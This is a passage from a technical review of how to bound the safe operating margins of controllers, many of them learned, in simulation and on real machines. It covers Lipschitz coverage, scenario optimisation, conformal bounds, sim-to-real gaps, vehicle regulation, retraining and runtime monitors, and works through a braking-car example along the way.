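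Verdicts can also change by chance near the threshold. In the driving task SafetyCar, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy fails without noise, where the upper bound on its failure rate is 5.1 per cent, but passes with action noise of 0.05 and 0.10, where the bounds are 4.9 and 4.8 per cent. Noise probably doesn't improve the driving, since sampling error is large enough to explain the differences between the underlying failure rates of 4.6, 4.4 and 4.4 per cent.

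#### The text against the tables

Several statements in the text of *CORE-RL* don't match its tables. For example, the text gives an upper bound of 1.04 per cent for both policies that pass without noise, but that is the bound for the four-legged robot, and the bound in SafetyPointGoal is 3.28 per cent.

The text calls the TRPO-Lagrangian policy for SafetyCar unreliable under delay and tolerant of randomised dynamics, meaning random changes to the vehicle's physics in each episode. But judged by the failure bounds, the policy passes 7 of 12 delay settings, including all those with a delay of two or five time steps, and only 1 of 12 settings with randomised dynamics. The text refers here to plots of reward rather than failures, which may explain the confusion.

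In a summary of the results at different thresholds, the four-legged robot under adversarial noise passes at the 5 per cent threshold because its bound averages 3.2 per cent over nine settings. Two of the nine fail, with bounds of 5.1 and 6.9 per cent. An average can't certify a region, because the robot may have to work in one of the failing settings. Readers who want to use these certificates need the bounds for the individual settings.

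### Covering the space between tested points

Testing one deviation can support a claim about nearby deviations if the analyst knows a Lipschitz constant L for the score Γ, meaning that moving a distance r changes Γ by at most L × r. If the tested deviation has a positive score, every deviation less than Γ/L away from it is also safe.

The limit can be worked out by hand for the braking car. With x and y again standing for brake loss and delay, each scaled to run from 0 to 1,

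Γ = 15 − 12.1/(1 − 0.5x) − 5.5y

As x increases, Γ falls at a rate of 6.05/(1 − 0.5x)², which reaches its maximum of 24.2 m per unit at x = 1. As y increases, Γ falls at a constant 5.5 m per unit. The steepest fall in any direction is therefore √(24.2² + 5.5²), or about 24.8 m per unit. The nominal score is 2.9 m, so every deviation within 2.9/24.8 = 0.117 of the nominal point is safe.

The lower bound on the tolerance radius is 0.117, and the known crash at a distance of 0.40 gives an upper bound. The true value is 0.327. Only a better limit or more tested points can raise the lower bound.

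The lower end is so conservative because Γ falls fastest at half-strength brakes, far from the nominal point. Within 0.29 of the nominal point, Γ never falls faster than 10 m per unit. An analyst who knew this could guarantee a radius of 2.9/10 = 0.29, close to the true radius, without running another simulation.

Testing more points also helps, but the number needed rises sharply near the edge of the safe region. With the limit of 24.8, an evenly spaced grid of about ten points guarantees a radius of 0.2. A radius of 0.3 takes more than 300 points, because the scores near the edge are small and each point guarantees only a tiny circle around itself.

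#### The cost of more parameters

The number of points grows rapidly with the number of parameters. The table shows how many grid cells it takes to put every deviation in the range within 0.05 of a tested point:

| Parameters | Cells along each axis | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 225 |
| 4 | 20 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 25 | 244 million |
| 10 | 32 | about 10¹⁵ |

Each extra parameter multiplies the number of cells, and the cells must also get narrower because a cell's corners lie farther from its centre in more dimensions. Each cell needs its own lower search. Ruling out a 1 per cent failure rate takes 299 random runs for any number of parameters, which is the main reason to settle for a rate.

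#### Where the limit comes from

A sealed unit doesn't come with a value of L, and an estimate from test results may be too low, because the steepest slope observed can't exceed the true limit. An estimate that is too low makes the calculated safe radius too large. Suppose the analyst tests the braking car at full and 95 per cent brake strength, and with and without a short delay. The slopes are 6.4 and 5.5 m per unit, which combine to 8.4. Dividing 2.9 by 8.4 gives a supposedly safe radius of 0.345, but the car crashes at a distance of 0.327.

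For some learned controllers, there may be no useful limit on the slope of Γ. For example, a policy that switches from braking to swerving at some threshold can make Γ jump, and a jump has no finite slope. The scores of the learned cruise-control and water-tank controllers fell abruptly at the edge of their safe regions.

The argument also requires the true Γ at every tested point, but the lower search can report a score that is too high. A second limit, on how fast the score changes with the starting conditions, can bound this error. At the nominal point, the braking car's score changes by at most 2.2 m for every m/s of arrival speed, so testing speeds every 0.1 m/s gives Γ to within 0.11 m. For a system with many starting conditions, this requires another large grid.

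### Scenario optimisation

Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications*, look for the largest disturbance a system can withstand without knowing its equations. They also design the controller at the same time. For a finished controller, only the size of the disturbance remains to be found, and the method works like this:

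1. Draw M disturbance sequences at random, all scaled to fit within a size of 1.
2. Find the largest multiplier μ at which the system passes with every one of the M sequences.
3. Count the sequences whose removal would change the answer. With only μ to choose, there is usually one, the sequence that stopped μ from going higher.
4. Put M, this count and the chosen confidence into a formula that bounds the chance that a new random sequence of size μ causes a failure.

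The same method works for fixed deviations. For the braking car, each scenario is a random brake loss and delay, each between 0 and 1, and a random arrival speed. The multiplier μ scales the loss and the delay. With 299 scenarios, the largest μ at which all of them pass will typically be about 0.29, and the formula gives a failure rate of at most 2.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The car is safe in every case only up to μ = 0.235. The scenarios typically give a higher value because random draws seldom combine the greatest loss, the longest delay and the highest speed. Scenario optimisation therefore tends to overstate the strict tolerance, although its bound on the failure rate is correct.

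The 2.3 per cent bound is looser than the 1 per cent that 299 runs without a violation support when the size is fixed in advance. It is looser because the formula has to cover problems with many adjustable quantities, where the analyst can't know beforehand how many scenarios will determine the answer.

The theorem of Ait Si and colleagues requires scenarios drawn independently from one distribution and a solver that always returns the same answer for the same scenarios. It also assumes a fixed starting state, so if the starting state varies, the analyst must include it in the scenarios, as in the braking example. The system can be a black box as long as the tester can impose each disturbance and record what happens.

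### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction uses the ranking of past runs to bound the score of the next one. Suppose an analyst makes 99 independent runs of the nominal braking car and sorts their scores. A hundredth run is equally likely to take any place in the order, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of scoring below the fifth-lowest of the 99. That fifth-lowest score is typically about 3.1 m, so the analyst can say that a new run has at least a 95 per cent chance of stopping that far or farther from the obstacle.

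This bounds the size of the margin as well as the chance of failure, without assuming a particular distribution. However, the 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the analyst might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a bound that holds for fewer than 95 per cent of future runs. The bound also doesn't limit how bad the worst 5 per cent of runs can be, so it can't replace Γ.

The next run must come from the same distribution as the first 99. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this condition. Its method forecasts how a run in progress will continue and uses calibration runs from a simulator to bound the forecast's error. It then assumes a limit ε on the statistical distance between the distributions of simulated and real runs. One such distance, total variation, is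 the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If it is at most 0.05, a bound that holds for 95 per cent of simulated runs holds for at least 90 per cent of real ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ε is often not known exactly, and the guarantee may not hold if the true distance exceeds the assumed limit.

### Surrogate models

Pedrielli and colleagues propose Part-X, an algorithm for getting a statistical guarantee from steered samples. It divides the search space into boxes and fits a Gaussian process to the scores in each box. This statistical model predicts the score at untested points and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

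Part-X classifies a box as safe if even the pessimistic predictions in it are above zero, and as violating if even the optimistic ones are below zero. It splits any undecided box and samples further, favouring places where the model predicts low scores. It also takes occasional samples in boxes it has already classified, and withdraws a classification if the new scores contradict it. At the end, it reports where violations probably lie and what share of the space they occupy. It can also analyse the runs from another search, which makes it useful after a falsifier has found no violation.

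The samples don't have to be independent because the guarantee comes from the model, which assumes that the score is continuous within each region and varies roughly as the Gaussian process describes. Part-X can handle a jump between regions because it divides the space. But it would probably miss the faulty unit that ignores arrivals between 9.40 and 9.41 m/s, since a smooth model fitted to the surrounding speeds would predict a comfortable margin there with little uncertainty. Part-X also assumes that the same input always produces the same run.

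### Lower bounds from the equations

When the equations of the controlled system are known, mathematical analysis can provide guarantees that sampling can't. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems*, Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani (2024) study resilience, the largest disturbance a system tolerates. For linear systems, they compute it exactly if the requirement is to stay within a safe set for a fixed time or to reach a target at an exact time, and approximate it if the requirement is to reach a target at some point within a period. For nonlinear systems, they use linear approximations and solvers that check logical formulas about numbers.

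Das and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 to continuous-time systems with STL requirements. They first calculate an envelope that contains every path the system could take under a disturbance of a given size. They then score a sample of paths across the envelope. If every possible disturbance value lies within a distance h of a sampled one, and the lowest sampled score exceeds the Lipschitz constant times h, the paths in between also meet the requirement. This is the grid argument from the braking example, but the constant now comes from the equations.

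The result depends greatly on how tightly the envelope fits. For an electric motor that must stay within safe limits for 20 seconds, Das and colleagues guarantee safety under disturbances of up to 0.21. With a cruder envelope from earlier work, the guarantee is still correct but covers disturbances only up to 0.0000000002, which is too small to be useful.

The argument seems weaker for "eventually" requirements. Each sampled path assumes a fixed disturbance, and different paths may reach the target at different times. A disturbance that changes over time could move the motor from one path to another so that it never reaches the target. The second motor requirement is to reach a target between 15 and 20 seconds, so the guarantee that it holds for disturbances up to 0.019 needs further argument.

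These bounds apply to a disturbance that is added to the equations of motion and may change at every moment. This covers more than a constant fault of the same size, but weak brakes or a delay don't translate directly into such a disturbance. The main theorem also requires a linear system with a known matrix. The nonlinear version holds only near an equilibrium, and Das and colleagues subtract an allowance for the error of the linear approximation.

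Their most practical example is an autonomous car that has to stay at least 3 m from a fire truck at a crossroads. They linearise the vehicle model and guarantee this distance as long as the disturbance to the car's speed stays below 2.09 m/s. In a test with a disturbance of 3 m/s, the vehicles collide. If the linear model describes the vehicle well enough, the largest disturbance the car can tolerate is therefore between 2.09 and 3 m/s, a much narrower range than for the braking car.

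## Whether a margin found in simulation holds on the real machine

Every radius, map and bound so far describes a simulated machine. Engineers call the difference between the simulator's behaviour and the real system's the reality gap. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, finds that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also passes on the robot.

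### Wrong values and missing physics

A simulator may have the right equations but the wrong numbers, for example full-strength brakes when the real ones have 90 per cent of that strength. The real machine then corresponds to one of the deviations δ, which the failure map already covers. If the equations leave out something that the real machine does, there may be no δ that reproduces it, in which case the search never tests it.

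A few real stops help tell these cases apart. Suppose the braking car's real brakes take 0.3 s to build up to full force, which the simulator ignores. An engineer who attributes the longer stops to brake strength calculates a strength of 0.77 from a stop at 5 m/s, 0.86 at 9 m/s and 0.88 at 11 m/s. Brake strength is supposed to be constant, so it is probably the wrong parameter to adjust. A delay of 0.15 s fits all three stops to within 2 cm, so the delay parameter can stand in for the missing effect here.

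With enough adjustable parameters, a wrong model can fit the test data. The overheating brakes described earlier, which drop to 60 per cent strength below 5.5 m/s, stop the car in 10.1 m from 9 m/s and 14.1 m from 11 m/s. A simulator with constant brakes matches both distances exactly if the brake strength is 1.26 and the delay is 0.41 s, though neither value describes the real car. From 20 m/s, it predicts a stopping distance 2 m too short. The engineer therefore needs more test stops than parameters, over a wide range of speeds.

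### Errors in both directions

A simulator that leaves out the build-up of brake force gives the nominal car a worst-case score of 2.9 m, when it should be about 1.3 m. Leaving out air resistance, which helps the car stop, makes the score slightly too low. The same simulator can make both errors, and its output doesn't show which is larger.

*SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares robot policies in paired simulated and real episodes. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 pairs the policy succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 it succeeded only in reality. A wrong parameter value explains part of the gap. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so it moved more easily. One policy put an object in the bin in all nine simulated episodes but in only three of nine real ones. A tolerance analysis that varied the bin's mass might have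 revealed this problem in advance.

Some violations exist only in the simulator. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports 11,160 simulated flights of a drone's software, with pilot commands and faults arriving at awkward moments. The 77 failed flights fell into 11 kinds of failure, three of which came from mistakes in the rules for judging a flight. The team tested six of the other eight on a real drone. Four recurred, and the team traced the remaining two to a crude simulation of the geofence, the virtual boundary the drone must not cross.

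Two simulators can also disagree about the same test. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) compares two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, on scenarios with a pedestrian. Of 229 scenarios unsafe in PreScan, only 78 were unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, whereas 212 of the 236 unsafe in Pro-SiVIC were also unsafe in PreScan. When the simulators disagree about a scenario, at least one must be wrong, but the comparison can't show which.

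A simulator can miss a common failure. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a drone fault that disrupted about one in seven real take-offs for several months and never appeared in simulation. At that rate, twenty real take-offs would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposing it.

### Learned controllers on real hardware

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two identical networks to balance a pole on a cart. One learned on a detailed model of their laboratory rig, the other on a linear model without friction. Training ended when a network balanced the simulated pole for 20 seconds in 95 per cent of attempts. On the real rig, the network from the linear model failed in three of five runs, and in the other two the cart shook constantly. The network from the detailed model kept the pole up in all five runs, even when someone tapped it up to about 14 degrees off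 vertical.

The failed network had also balanced the pole when Xu and Tran tested it in the detailed simulation, so a check on whether the pole stayed up would have passed it. However, the cart went slightly beyond its limit of 0.2 m from the centre, so an "always" requirement on its position would have given the run a negative score.

A wider range of starting conditions separated the networks more clearly. The failed network stabilised the pole in 20 per cent of 80,979 simulated starts on the detailed model, and the other in 57 per cent. The starts cluster around ones known to be manageable, so these figures are useful only for comparing the networks. Xu and Tran suspect that the missing cart friction was a main cause of the failure. Among the 12 model parameters, cart friction ranked fifth in influence for the failed network and ninth for the other.

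In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, Xu and Tran (2026) tried the harder task of swinging the pole up from below, starting with a controller that worked in a noise-free simulation. On the rig, its motor voltage jumped from −6.5 to +9.1 volts in 0.02 s. The cart slipped, a plastic wheel broke, and the experiment ended after about two seconds. Adding moderate noise to the simulation afterwards reproduced the violent switching, so a noisier test beforehand could have prevented the damage.

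They then smoothed the commands and trained seven more policies, most of them with randomised parameters. Six of the seven swung the pole up in all 100 simulated runs without noise, but only one of the seven worked on the rig. That policy was the only one to succeed in all 100 runs at the harshest simulated disturbance, where the others succeeded in between 0 and 88. In this experiment, the simulated runs with disturbance were therefore a better guide to which policy would work on the rig than the runs without noise, but one success is too little to establish a rule.

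A simulator that perfectly matches one machine may not match another of the same design. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built robots that play video games by watching a screen and moving a joystick. Their policies learned on a real robot for six hours, without a simulator. When moved to a second robot built to the same design, the policies did worse in all six games. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. Javed and colleagues attribute the losses to slight physical differences between the robots. In two of the games, they let the policies keep learning on the new robot, and performance improved. An analyst who takes a deviation range from one prototype would miss such differences between machines.

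### Replaying simulated tests

The most direct check is to repeat simulated passes and failures on the real machine and count how often the results agree. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a self-driving car that turns right as a pedestrian dummy crosses, hesitates and walks on. The centres of the car and the pedestrian always had to be more than 2.5 m apart.

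Of the 1,294 variations simulated, 2 per cent broke the requirement. Seven of the 1,294 were chosen for a test track. Cases labelled F had failed in simulation, cases labelled M had passed but had test parameters close to those of failing cases, and cases labelled S had passed, as had all the cases with similar parameters.

| Case | Smallest distance, simulated (m) | Smallest distance, real runs (m) | Real runs that broke the requirement |
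|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

On the real machine, five of the eight runs of cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe, including one collision, and 14 of the 15 runs of cases that had passed were safe. Under strict satisfaction, a case fails if any of its runs is unsafe, so both simulated failures were confirmed and one of the five simulated passes was wrong. Fifteen runs are also very few. Even if they had been a random sample, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure rate would be 28 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

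M3, the pass that failed when replayed, had a larger simulated distance than M1, M2 or S1. Its score didn't indicate a risk of failure, but it was close to failures on the map. An analyst choosing which passes to replay should also look at their neighbours' scores.

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) found that simulated passes predicted real results much less reliably than simulated failures did. They added patches of noise to the camera images of a rover that steers by sight, ran each of 60 noise patterns twice in simulation, and compared every run with the real rover's result for that pattern. The real rover failed on the same pattern for 58 of the 61 simulated failures and 28 of the 59 simulated passes.

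The real track had tighter turns than the simulated one, so some of those 28 errors probably come from the track. The deviations were image noise, which may transfer differently from a change in mass or friction. Still, a simulated pass was wrong in 7 per cent of the car's runs and 47 per cent of the rover comparisons, so an analyst can't assume that one machine's error rate applies to another.

Fremont and colleagues also checked how far the simulator was from being accurate enough to guarantee results on the track. For four track runs, they measured when and how the pedestrian moved, put those values into the simulator and ran it five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in position or timing, in metres or seconds. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, while repeated simulations differed from each other by only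 1 to 4. A simulated pass guarantees a real one only if its score exceeds the mismatch between the real and simulated paths, and the simulated passes scored only 1.6 to 3.5 m.

### Simulation-gap functions

A simulation-gap function bounds the mismatch one time step at a time, so an analysis can allow for it. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, construct one as follows:

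1. Take a simple model and a more accurate system that advance by the same time step.
2. Choose sample states and control inputs so that every possible state x lies within a distance ε_x of a sampled state, and every input u within ε_u of a sampled input.
3. Run both systems for one step from each sampled pair and record how far apart they end up in each state variable.
4. Fit a function γ(x, u) that is at least as large as every recorded difference but otherwise as small as possible. They use a small neural network.
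5. Add a constant to cover the points between samples: L₁√(ε_x² + ε_u²) + L_xε_x + L_uε_u. Here L₁ is a Lipschitz constant for γ, and L_x and L_u are Lipschitz constants for the true gap.
6. Treat the accurate system's next state as the model's prediction plus or minus this total. A controller that meets its requirement for every value in that band also meets it on the accurate system.

For the braking car, suppose real tests show that its deceleration differs from the model's by at most 0.3 m/s² at the tested speeds, and that another 0.1 m/s² covers the speeds in between. If the analyst therefore assumes a deceleration of 5g − 0.4, the nominal score from 11 m/s falls from 2.9 to 1.8 m, and the tolerable loss of brake strength falls from 19.3 to 11.3 per cent. This margin is better supported, provided the gap between model and car is no larger with weak brakes than with good ones. To check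 that, the analyst has to include the deviation δ among the sampled quantities.

Sangeerth and Jagtap tested the method on a wheeled robot that can move in any direction. In the simulator Gazebo, a controller designed with the simple model alone hit an obstacle, while one designed with the gap function reached its target. But the fitted part of the bound was as high as 0.11 m per step, and by their formula the constant adds about 0.2 m. The robot moves at most 0.3 m along each axis in a step, so the bound is very cautious.

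The method assumes that the accurate system always responds in the same way. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller built with an earlier gap function in a version of Gazebo where random variation breaks this assumption. It collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. They then measured the average next state over 1,000 repetitions of each sampled step and added an allowance for sampling error. A new controller built this way had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

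The new guarantee holds with a probability of about 96 per cent, but it covers only the average trajectory. That trajectory can pass safely between two obstacles even when individual runs hit one or the other.

The published bound on the gap for this robot is about 0.11 m per step, but the paper's formula and constants give about 0.02 m. The robot can move at most 0.01 m in a 0.01 s step. If the controller was designed with the same step, a gap of either size could push the robot into an obstacle faster than it could drive away, and no controller could guarantee avoiding a collision. The 1,000 clean runs are good evidence about that starting point, but they don't confirm the guarantee.

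Both papers also estimate Lipschitz constants from data, so the bound may be too small. More importantly, the "accurate system" in all of their demonstrations is another simulator, either Gazebo or PyBullet. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurements on real machines to future work, perhaps partly because so many samples are needed. Covering the first robot's 3 by 3 m floor at the published spacing takes more than 28,000 positions, each with many possible commands.

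### From the failure map to one real machine

Without a formal bound, an analyst can still support a claim about a particular machine in four steps.

**Measuring the real parameters** of the braking car means stopping it from several speeds and logging the time between each command and the response. Suppose the measured brake strength is 93 ± 3 per cent and the delay is 0.08 ± 0.02 s.

On the failure map, the worst-case score is 1.1 m at the measured values and 0.46 m at the unfavourable end of both measurements (90 per cent and 0.10 s). The car is inside the tolerance set but close to its edge.

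The analyst should replay simulated cases near the boundary on the real machine, including passes as well as failures. Extra load can imitate weak brakes, and a device that holds back each command can imitate delay. A soft dummy should replace the obstacle. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) tests selecting passes that had above-median steering, position error or uncertainty in simulation. The time each run takes limits how many replays are possible. At 10 to 15 minutes per run, as on the track used by Fremont and colleagues, the 59 clean runs needed to rule out a 5 per cent failure rate take 10 to 15 hours.

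The analyst reruns the simulation with the measured parameters and compares the whole simulated trace with the real one, moment by moment. If the real car stops 0.2 m later than simulated, 0.26 m of the 0.46 m margin remains, but if it stops 0.6 m later, the margin is gone, even if every replay happened to pass.

The choice of measure affects this comparison because correlation ignores magnitude, as cosine similarity does in the upper search. *RoboBuilder* (2026), which filmed simulated robot designs crossing a real course, found the same weakness in 12 attempts, where correlation didn't separate the real passes from the real failures. The error in final progress did separate them, at 0 for passes and 0.14 to 0.86 for failures. Dynamic time warping, which stretches the time axis to align two traces and then averages the remaining differences, also separated passes from failures.

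A mismatch can also show which part of the simulator is wrong. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a real robot that stalls while opening a drawer. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the robot approaches the same way but opens the drawer easily, so the fault is most likely in the simulated drawer. The survey also describes a statistical method that combines simulated and real trials. The method gives a valid confidence interval for real performance with 20 to 25 per cent fewer hardware trials, but engineers must recheck its correction whenever the policy or the conditions change.

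### What regulators require

Official rules cover when simulation counts as evidence for road vehicles. In vehicle type-approval law, the annex *Conditions for the use of virtual testing methods* requires the manufacturer to supply the mathematical model and use a physical test to validate it against actual test conditions. The EU's rules for automated driving systems give criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains".

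The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate robust design and validation "through simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials". A tolerance margin from simulation alone would therefore not be enough. The draft regulation also required manufacturers to show that each of these methods, including the simulation toolchain, is credible (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*).

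The most detailed procedure is a protocol from Euro NCAP (2025), a safety-rating body whose tests are separate from legal approval. The carmaker first compares its simulation with its own physical tests, using a standard score for how well the curves match. It then predicts a colour-coded result for each cell in a grid of test conditions, much like a failure map. Euro NCAP picks cells at random, obtains the carmaker's simulated data for them, and tests those cells physically. Random selection prevents the carmaker from choosing only the cells where its simulator works well.

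## Repairing, monitoring and reporting after the analysis

When a replay on the real machine confirms a violation close to the nominal point, an engineer can restrict the machine's operating conditions, retrain the controller, add a monitor with a backup controller, or reject the controller.

A restriction is often the quickest remedy, and it works even with a sealed unit. In the worst corner of its deviation range, with half-strength brakes and a half-second delay, the braking car needs 0.5v + v²/5 metres to stop. At 7.5 m/s that is 15 m, so a limit of 7.5 m/s at the 15 m mark makes the whole range safe, but it lowers the top arrival speed by about a third. If stricter maintenance keeps brake strength at 90 per cent or more and the delay at 0.1 s or less, the car can arrive at 11 m/s and still stop with 0.46 m to spare. Someone has to enforce either restriction, though, and a speed limit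 is easier to enforce than a minimum brake strength.

Retraining makes most sense when the dangerous deviation will be common in service. It needs the network and its training set-up, which usually only the vendor has. It also produces a new controller, so the old controller's test results no longer apply.

A monitor suits rare deviations that it can detect in time and that a simpler controller can handle. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares the computation that shields and local repair need when new obstacles appear after deployment. A shield, which overrides unsafe commands, has to keep running, while a local repair of the network takes computing time once per change. The paper also reports that retraining the whole network often became infeasible as obstacles accumulated, whereas local repair restored safety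 every time. Local repair verifies the network along with a safety certificate, so an outsider can't use it on a sealed unit.

Rejection is the right choice if the real machine's measured parameters lie at or beyond the violation and no practical restriction can keep them away from it. It's also reasonable when several repairs in a row have only moved the failure somewhere else.

### Three ways to retrain

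Domain randomisation maximises the controller's average reward over the parameter values it trains on, so it can select a policy that crashes at some of them. Suppose one policy earns 100 at nine of ten equally likely brake strengths but crashes at the tenth and earns −200, while another earns 60 at all ten. The first averages 70 and the second 60, so domain randomisation selects the first. The method also does not reward the controller for handling values outside the chosen range.

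Adversarial training concentrates on bad cases. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) maximise the average return (total reward) of the worst fraction α of runs. This equals the lowest average return an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities of the runs, if it could make no run more than 1/α times as likely. With α at 10 per cent, the adversary could make a bad run up to ten times as likely. Errors in the simulator's physics also make some runs more likely than expected, so this training can protect against them.

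AD-RRL collects runs with the current policy and trains a diffusion model on them, a generative model that turns random noise into a plausible run in many small steps. It steers those steps towards low returns, trains the policy on the resulting runs, and repeats the process.

AD-RRL interacted only with the nominal simulator during training. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, it earned an average return of 4,358 at the nominal values, compared with 2,385 for domain randomisation with the standard algorithm PPO and 1,894 for PPO alone. When Foffano and colleagues changed masses, friction or gravity, AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods in most tasks, although its returns fell at some extreme values. It took 3 days and 20 hours to train on a cluster node, while PPO took half an hour on a laptop. Training against the worst case can also reduce returns. M2TD3, another method that does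 this, earned 362 on the one-legged Hopper, where PPO alone earned 2,999. These returns don't show whether any of the controllers would meet a safety requirement.

The third approach puts falsification inside the training loop. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, trained a simulated ship to give way to another vessel under the international collision rules. In each round, a search made up to 320 attempts per encounter to steer the other vessel so that the current policy would break a rule. The other vessel had to obey the rules itself, so the learner was at fault for any violation. The resulting scenarios went into a pool of 1,024, where new ones replaced the oldest, and the policy trained on random draws from the pool.

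Müller and colleagues compared the results with a policy trained on random encounters. The ranges cover three search methods, each with ten training runs:

| Measure | Trained on random encounters | Trained on falsifying encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance, random test scenarios | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Rule compliance, falsifying test scenarios | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Reached the goal, random test scenarios | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |

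The compliance figures count only scenarios in which a rule applied. If scenarios in which no rule applied also count as passes, every policy scores above 95 per cent on the random test, and the improvement almost disappears.

The training roughly doubled compliance on the falsifying scenarios, but more than a quarter of those encounters still ended in a violation, and the ship reached its goal much less often. The test scenarios came from the training pools, which were built by searches against earlier versions of the policies. A new search against each final policy might well find more violations. An engineer using the method for tolerance analysis would have to vary the ship's own parameters as well as the traffic.

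### Why a repair needs a fresh search

Suppose an analyst reports that the braking car crashes at an initial speed of 11 m/s, with 80 per cent brake strength and no delay. The vendor makes the unit brake 0.2 m earlier and reruns the case, and the car now stops 7.5 cm from the obstacle.

The repair fixed the reported crash, which was at a distance of 0.40 from the nominal point, but it didn't make the car tolerate every deviation up to 0.40. The car still crashes just beyond 0.35, with brakes at about 86 per cent and a delay of 0.1 s, a case the analyst had never found. The repair raised the tolerance radius only from 0.33 to 0.35.

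Retraining is riskier than moving a braking point, because new weights can change the controller's behaviour in cases that used to be safe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) tests a partial remedy by fine-tuning on the failures together with safe examples from the original controller. A verifier rechecks the controller after each repair, and the loop ends only when the verifier issues a certificate. One of the other methods tested adds a small patch network for the unsafe regions, but the verifier doesn't support the patched network's structure, so that repair ends without a certificate.

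For a black box, the nearest substitute for this check is a new search of the repaired controller. It should follow a few rules:

- The analyst reruns the old violations first, because this is quick, but counts a pass only as evidence that the vendor fixed those cases.
- The new search uses new random seeds. The old seeds would start it from the same deviations and starting conditions, which the vendor may have used for retraining.
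- Both layers get the same budget as before. A smaller budget would probably find fewer violations and make the repair look better than it is.
- The old controller goes through the same new search. Repeated searches of one Lunar-Lander controller gave nearest violations that differed about tenfold, so an apparent improvement can be pure luck.
- The analyst also checks that the controller still does its job, since the ships became more compliant but reached their goals less often.

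If the vendor trains on the violations from the new search, those become known cases too, and the next version needs another search.

### Turning the failure map into an alarm

If the machine can estimate its parameters in service, a monitor can look up the worst-case score for those values on the failure map and raise an alarm when the score is too low.

The braking car could estimate its brake strength and delay from each ordinary stop. Suppose the latest estimates are 91 ± 2 per cent and 0.12 ± 0.03 s. The score looks safe at the central values (0.38 m), but it is −0.25 m at the unfavourable end of both estimates (89 per cent and 0.15 s), so the monitor should raise the alarm. It could also limit the arrival speed to 10.9 m/s, at which the car would just stop in time.

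The alarm threshold should be above zero because the lower search may have missed the worst run and the real car may stop later than the simulated one. If real stops have been up to 0.3 m longer than simulated ones, the threshold should be at least 0.3 m. Between grid points, the safest score to use is the lowest among the surrounding points.

The estimates can also be wrong. Gentle stops at 3 m/s² won't reveal that worn brakes can't exceed 4 m/s², so the monitor will still record full braking strength. A sudden leak won't show up until the next stop. Safety-critical parameters may therefore need a deliberate test, such as one firm stop before each shift.

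### When the parameters can't be measured

When a parameter is hard to estimate in service, the engineer can assume the worst value in the range, as with the 7.5 m/s speed limit, or monitor the effect of a deviation instead of the parameter.

Suppose the braking car's brakes can deliver 8 m/s² at full strength, but the sealed unit commands only 5. If the brakes weaken to 80 per cent strength, a monitor measures a deceleration of 4 m/s² and detects the shortfall, whether worn pads or a heavy load caused it. If the monitor takes 0.3 s to react and then commands full braking, which yields 6.4 m/s², a car arriving at 11 m/s stops with 4.4 m to spare. The monitor can prevent the crash only because the unit left some braking force unused; if the unit had already commanded full braking, the alarm would come too late.

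In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the learned controller's commands and hands control to a simpler backup when they look unsafe. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, tested this on several simulated systems, including a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Their learned policy chooses both a command and how long to hold it, up to 0.4 s. Before each command, the monitor uses a linear model to predict the pendulum's angle at the end of the hold. If the predicted angle is too large, a classical linear-quadratic controller takes over and holds its command for only 0.05 s.

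They then changed the pendulum's mass by 30 per cent in each direction. The policy couldn't observe the mass, and the monitor and backup kept their nominal settings. The figures are averages over 100 episodes:

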